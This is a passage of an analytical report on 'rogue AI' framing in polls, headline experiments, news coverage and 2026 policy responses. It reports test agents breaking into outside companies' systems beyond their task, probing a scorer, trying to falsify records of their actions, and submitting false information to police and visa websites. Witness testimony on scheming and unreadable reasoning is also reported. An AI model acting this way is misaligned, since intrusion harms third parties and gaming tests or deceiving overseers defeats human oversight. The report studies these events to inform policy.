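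Money worries may matter more than films or news. Caroline Orr Bueno, a behavioural scientist quoted by Newswav, says that some people fear Skynet but most are far more worried about their pay and the cost of utilities. Jain's figures are consistent with this. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and those who thought it would probably end humanity were barely more likely to name it, at about 7%.

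These answers count against the claim that Skynet dominates public opinion, but they don't show what the 33% who chose autonomous agents had in mind. Some may have pictured a conscious enemy and others a program that deletes the wrong database, and the question didn't distinguish between the two.

Consciousness seems to affect how people judge AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports survey data from 2023 in which people were more concerned about sentient AI than about AI in general. The statements about sentient AI and about all AI came from separate surveys, so differences between the surveys could explain some of this gap. People were also more concerned about human-like and animal-like AIs, and felt more socially connected to them. They saw sentient AI as a threat, but they also cared more about its treatment than the researchers had expected. A story about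 a machine that feels may therefore increase sympathy as well as fear.

### What headlines change

Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of news by randomly assigning what each participant read. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

Each person in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

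The researchers wanted to test the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI is already doing. The table shows how existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. A dagger marks a change that stayed statistically significant after they corrected for the large number of comparisons.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
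| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28† | | +0.25† |
| The same | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18† | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, but the effect was small. The average rating rose by 0.25 on the five-point scale, equivalent to a quarter of the readers moving up one step and the rest not changing their answer. On the ten-point scale, the rise was proportionally smaller and could have been due to chance.

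There was little sign of distraction. The only result that clearly suggested it was the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction and didn't recur in June. People also continued to rate immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate ones.

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions in the same survey and report no later follow-up, so their study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The quarter-point effect could disappear by the next day, or build up in someone who reads such headlines every week. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender but not otherwise representative. Headlines in the restrained style of the New York Times may have less effect than the more lurid ones people see elsewhere.

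The experiments are weaker evidence about rogue AI. They varied the kind of risk, but did not compare a film clip with a dry report or the word "rogue" with a technical term. They measured 19 outcomes, including AI's perceived power and people's feelings towards it, but not whether people think AI is conscious or wishes them harm. Researchers could isolate the effect of "rogue" by showing two groups the same account of an incident, one headlined "AI agent goes rogue" and the other "AI agent cheats on test". They could then ask both groups what caused the damage and what should change, and repeat the questions a month later.

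### "Went rogue" or "gamed the test"

Journalists have both used and rejected the word "rogue" for incidents involving AI agents. Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, The Indian Express (2026) reported that people had widely described it as AI going "rogue". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, used the word, in quotation marks, when he asked OpenAI to release the agents' records. Live Science later ran the headline "No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Huggingface", while Scientific American wrote "AI agents went rogue again" about the British government's tests. Some researchers who study these incidents also use the word in their titles. These examples do not show whether using or rejecting the word was more common.

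The word "rogue" is accurate in that the agents acted outside human authority, and many of them recognised this. But it also suggests that they had changed sides, when they were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. A reader who sees only the headline doesn't learn about the test, the filters OpenAI had switched off or the shared package service that connected the agents.

News articles often include context that their headlines lack. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, for example, quotes Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace, who says the models "did not need malicious intent to cause harm". He advises developers to define which methods are unacceptable and to enforce those limits through the surrounding infrastructure, instead of relying on the model to stay within them.

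The same article also shows how dramatic wording can obscure a cause. It opens by saying that every advanced model seems to have "broken free" and launched a devastating attack. It then explains that in tests of Anthropic's models, and in another incident disclosed by Meta, the sandbox was mistakenly connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. An outside company, Irregular, ran the tests in both cases. The article says the main reason for the escapes is that the models "are designed to do exactly that", which confuses skill at hacking with permission to hack strangers.

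The Indian Express asked whether the agents had gone rogue and answered "Not necessarily". It explained reward hacking and said the concern is models finding unintended ways to reach an assigned objective, rather than models deliberately causing harm. This is closer to what the August investigations found, and it draws readers' attention to the objective and the scoring.

The Indian Express account left out a good deal. It said the agents went to Hugging Face for the test's answers, though most turned out to be mainly after information about the scorer. It also said OpenAI had not anticipated the method, although the agents' instructions had ruled it out. "Reward hacking" doesn't easily explain why some agents sacrificed their own attempts to help others. The term can also make the episode sound like a clever exam trick, even though another company had to rebuild part of its systems.

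Neither description covers the decisions people made. OpenAI's staff had seen warnings and resumed testing, but journalists writing in July couldn't have known that. By September, journalists could have written a more informative headline without technical terms: "AI agents stuck on a hacking test broke into another company after OpenAI missed warning signs".

### The television season an AI agent probably didn't delete

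On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster TV4 postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027, and several hundred people would have to help redo several hundred days of work.

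TV4 began to dispute the claim the same day. According to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, TV4's newsroom at first repeated it, but TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said it wasn't true. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Lindqvist later said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting on its own, and that the main problem was the failure of Mastiff's backup. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff to be the cause, "and not AI".

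The first explanation, that an AI agent was to blame, survived in headlines. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the deletion to an agent in its title but includes TV4's finding in the text. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* notes that TV4 had confirmed only a technical breakdown and leaves open whether an AI agent was to blame. Both titles include "reportedly", but people who read only the headlines may still remember that an agent deleted the show.

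Two days after TV4's statement, Infostart published *Az AI gondolt egyet, és törölt egy még be nem mutatott sorozatot* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means roughly that AI took it into its head to delete an unreleased series. The article says the AI "decided" to delete the whole season, but later reports that TV4 denied AI was responsible. Infostart took the story from another Hungarian site, which had relied on the English-language site CyberNews. None of these outlets had new evidence about the server. A claim published in several languages can look better supported, even when every version relies on the same unnamed sources.

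TV4's explanation is open to doubt. The broadcaster commissioned the show, it hasn't published the details of its investigation, and nobody outside TV4 has checked them. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that Lindqvist did not entirely rule out AI involvement. Human error wouldn't rule it out either, since giving an agent permission to delete the only edited copy would itself be a human error. But TV4 later said the cause was not AI, and the only evidence against that is what anonymous sources told one newspaper. There were therefore no good grounds for the headlines that blamed an agent, and they were probably wrong.

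Mistakes this basic appear to be uncommon in reports of agent failures. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports and found that two, including the Swedish case, conflicted with their sources. Another seven remained unconfirmed. Most of their corrections concerned a number, a date or a model's name. But they had already screened out reports that didn't meet their rules, so the share of false reports in the news as a whole may be higher.

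Some confirmed incidents from around the same time were much less like a film. According to Observator News, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent invented information about an unsolved murder to an American police website during a test task. The Insider adds that the company's agents had submitted 20 incomplete, false visa applications through the US State Department's website. Anthropic warned that models may use unintended strategies when given an impossible task. Such behaviour can waste the time of police and visa officers even if the models have no will of their own.

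### Whether alarming stories help AI companies

Some critics suspect that AI companies benefit from frightening stories. An essay in Undark discusses why the people who build and sell AI lead the warnings about it. One explanation it offers is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than dealing with the harm its products already cause. Frightening stories may also serve as advertising, because a model that can break into a company sounds powerful.

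Writing in TechRadar, the cybersecurity founder Ilia Kolochenko called Anthropic's disclosure that its models had attacked three organisations an "unimpressive marketing move", made in response to the attention OpenAI had received. He also argued that cheating and breaking the law are no sign of intelligence. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which fits his suspicion but also fits Anthropic checking its own tests after hearing what had happened at OpenAI. Admitting to three break-ins carries legal and commercial risks that the publicity would have to outweigh.

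Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so the incident doesn't fit the idea of a planned advertisement. A company can still choose how to describe a failure, and if it dwells on what the model was able to do, it may draw attention away from its own supervision. Journalists can do the same unintentionally, as when TechRadar wrote that OpenAI's models had "performed better than expected".

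Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms, which counts against part of the critics' argument. But their experiments measured what individuals think, and a company might care more about which problems legislators spend their time on.

Alarming stories about AI don't seem to be winning over the public, if they are meant to. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Investors and business customers may react differently to news of a model that can hack a company, but the polling didn't measure their views separately.

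## How the idea of rogue AI enters hearings, laws and policy

Politicians see the same films and headlines as everyone else, so a mistaken picture of rogue AI could shape laws. After the 2026 incidents, officials in the United States and Australia used the word "rogue" freely, but most of their questions and proposals concerned the companies' conduct, such as how they tested agents, when they noticed a problem and whom they told.

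### Two cases from before 2026

In 2017, the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study the social, economic and ethical implications of AI. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), records complaints from AI researchers that Hollywood and sensational news had given the public too negative a view of AI. The researchers thought this drew attention away from immediate threats and towards remote ones. The committee agreed that coverage was occasionally sensationalist, but it did not want the government to interfere with reporting or promote a wholly positive view. It relied on witnesses' opinions about the influence of films and news, and did not test whether films had changed anyone's beliefs or any minister's decision.

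In its summary, the committee set aside superintelligent machines and called the real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) quotes this passage and objects that the physicist Stephen Hawking had taken the danger from such machines seriously.

On 30 October 2023, the day President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, Fortune (2023) reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a sentient, rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed did not say that the film led to the order or changed anything in it. Two days later, another Fortune article (2023) claimed that the film's AI "helped inspire" Biden to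 sign, citing the same quotation.

The timing and the text of the order both count against the stronger claim. The White House had called in the heads of AI companies to discuss risks in May 2023, two months before the film opened. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it defined those models by their capabilities, including evading human control through deception. It did not mention sentience. The film may still have made Biden keener to act, but the text of the order would not show that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

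### The Senate investigates OpenAI

Before the attack on Hugging Face, US lawmakers mostly discussed AI agents as a security weakness that an enemy could exploit. In an opening statement at a House hearing on 4 June 2026, transcribed by Tech Policy Press, a member of Congress called such software a new "attack surface" and worried about coding tools built on foreign models. After July, lawmakers also had to consider agents that an American company was testing.

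Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 9 September. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes his letter, which mentions "AI models going rogue". But he mainly accused OpenAI of knowing what its agents were doing and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk notes that the outside review he cited did not determine when OpenAI knew. OpenAI's August report supports the accusation better because it describes the June warning after which staff let the run continue. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, Hawley sent 16 questions and asked for records of the company's policies and procedures.

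AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Van Hollen's request would help officials assess current systems, while much of Sanders's bill concerns systems that don't exist yet.

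### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). The title makes agents sound like an outside security threat, but Hawley told the hearing that they are "a product". MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he said he didn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence. He wanted companies to pay when their agents do things like crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank.

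*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes this as a push for "strict developer liability". Strict liability usually means that a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. The bill Hawley outlined is narrower, because it would make companies liable for agents they design recklessly and users liable for agents they deploy recklessly. A court might well find it reckless to continue a test after agents had taken over an internal system. But it might find only ordinary carelessness if an internet connection was left open by mistake, as in Anthropic's tests. The victim would then have to rely on existing negligence law.

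Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, asked Congress to consider true strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his view that criminal law is harder to apply because it traditionally requires proof that a person intended the act, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Hawley's bill would let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crime and failed to create reasonable safeguards. Prosecutors would have to prove what people at the company knew, but not what the agent "wanted".

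A California court may have to deal with a similar problem sooner. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law. It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

Some witnesses talked about what the agents knew. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, used the word "scheming" for models that knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) similarly said that the agents knew their actions were out of scope and went ahead anyway. Neither claim requires a conscious machine, and both men drew practical conclusions. Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout development, stronger monitoring,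 and keeping models' written reasoning readable. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away AI was from communicating in ways people can't interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had seen partly unreadable reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before, and he knew of no reliable way to monitor it. Much of the monitoring OpenAI has promised depends on reading models' written reasoning.

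The hearing also covered attacks by people using AI. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described one against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI tried thousands of password combinations and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. "Rogue AI" is a poor name for this case, since the AI was helping the attacker.

Senators also argued about China. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that it would not slow down if the United States did. Gallego doubted that China, whose government tightly controls the internet, would let agents operate unchecked. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

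### Who would investigate the next breach?

Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that companies may never report many incidents. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work.

Reporting helps only if someone can check the reports. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like the Hugging Face attack. They want a body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash, whereas METR's reviewers saw only what OpenAI allowed them to see.

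Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, likewise urges the government to examine systemic failures. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, blames the incident on OpenAI's choices, including switching off safeguards, and calls it a foreseeable failure of governance. Both articles are advocacy, but they point Congress to decisions it can regulate.

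### Australia and the late email

The Australian inquiry concerned a smaller breach and focused even more on disclosure. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney for the agent that had entered the Medicare statistics portal in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learnt of the breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated".

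KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* describes a "rogue" agent that "infiltrated" the portal, but the exchanges it reports are about who was told of the breach. Asked why OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers, Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical contacts. He said the company would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident, and that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI had just alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

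Kwon also supported mandatory incident reporting, though the company could have reported voluntarily in August. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. The government has set up a taskforce and is considering further regulation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that emails and texts showed delays in Canberra too, so mandatory reporting would also require people who are ready to receive the reports.

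### What the legal texts cover

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all describe dangerous behaviour in terms that don't depend on whether a model has a mind. Companies can voluntarily use the EU code to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception and power-seeking. Testers can look for both in what a model does, although the terms can sound like motives.

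SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its result and by the model's conduct. The result must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The conduct can be helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of the developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The comparison to a person only partly avoids the question of whether a model can commit a crime, because theft by a person normally requires intent.

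New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, with a shorter deadline for reports.

| Text | Date of effect | Internal use | Tool access and containment | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Risk assessment during development of models meant for the EU market | Lists tool access as a source of risk and sandboxes as a protection | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
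| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use | No specific rules for tools or sandboxes | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Within 72 hours |

These rules would have applied unevenly to the 2026 incidents. SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July agents tried to falsify records of their actions, so their behavior might have been reportable. The Medicare intrusion probably would not have been, since it injured nobody and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The EU code may not cover the research model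 behind most of the July attack, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market.

In the CNN report *What went wrong*, Gold (2026) says that strict containment rules govern research on dangerous viruses but that no such rules exist for AI agents. This is broadly right about the American laws, which require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan but don't set a minimum standard for a sandbox.

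On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. These measures address supervision more directly than talk of rebellion does, but the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at the hearing that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

### Does fiction divert policy or draw attention to it?

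No study isolates the effect of films or the word "rogue" on policy-makers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines measured the opinions of ordinary adults, while a senator also hears from staff, experts, companies and voters. Researchers can still compare what officials say and write with what each claim predicts.

In the autumn of 2026, officials were discussing most of the measures that Brookings recommends: testing before deployment, incident reporting, liability rules and licensing. None of the main proposals depended on whether an agent is conscious. Brookings makes a version of the claim that fiction diverts policy, but if it did, we would expect officials to spend their time on consciousness and hostility and neglect permissions and testing.

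The idea of rogue AI may also divert lawmakers' attention from everyday failures, such as an agent deleting a database or emailing the wrong person. California's thresholds exclude nearly all of these failures, and none of the three texts sets detailed limits on the permissions an ordinary business gives its agents. Films may have led legislators to concentrate on catastrophe, but researchers had also warned them about it, and they could reasonably leave smaller losses to contracts and negligence law.

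Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that New York City's council is considering a city-run "kill switch" and protections for whistleblowers. The switch resembles a film plot device, but nothing in the report suggests that the council got the idea from a film. At the council's hearing on 5 October, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. A switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their agents in June and didn't, so the whistleblower bill might help more than a switch in a similar case.

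Dramatic language can also make different dangers seem like one. In November, Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) opened with agents "going rogue", then reported a government watchdog's finding that four chatbots had helped testers plan terrorist attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan plans hearings on that finding in the new Congress. The watchdog was testing misuse by people, which requires different safeguards than the danger of an agent exceeding its task.

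The evidence that fiction draws useful attention is no stronger. Reed's remark is about one president's worries, and the 2026 inquiries followed real breaches and a prominent resignation, which would probably have prompted hearings even without films about AI. Fiction did help one witness make a dull problem, the limits on METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI, easy to understand. Kokotajlo, who was asking for more transparency about what happens inside AI companies, compared it to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.
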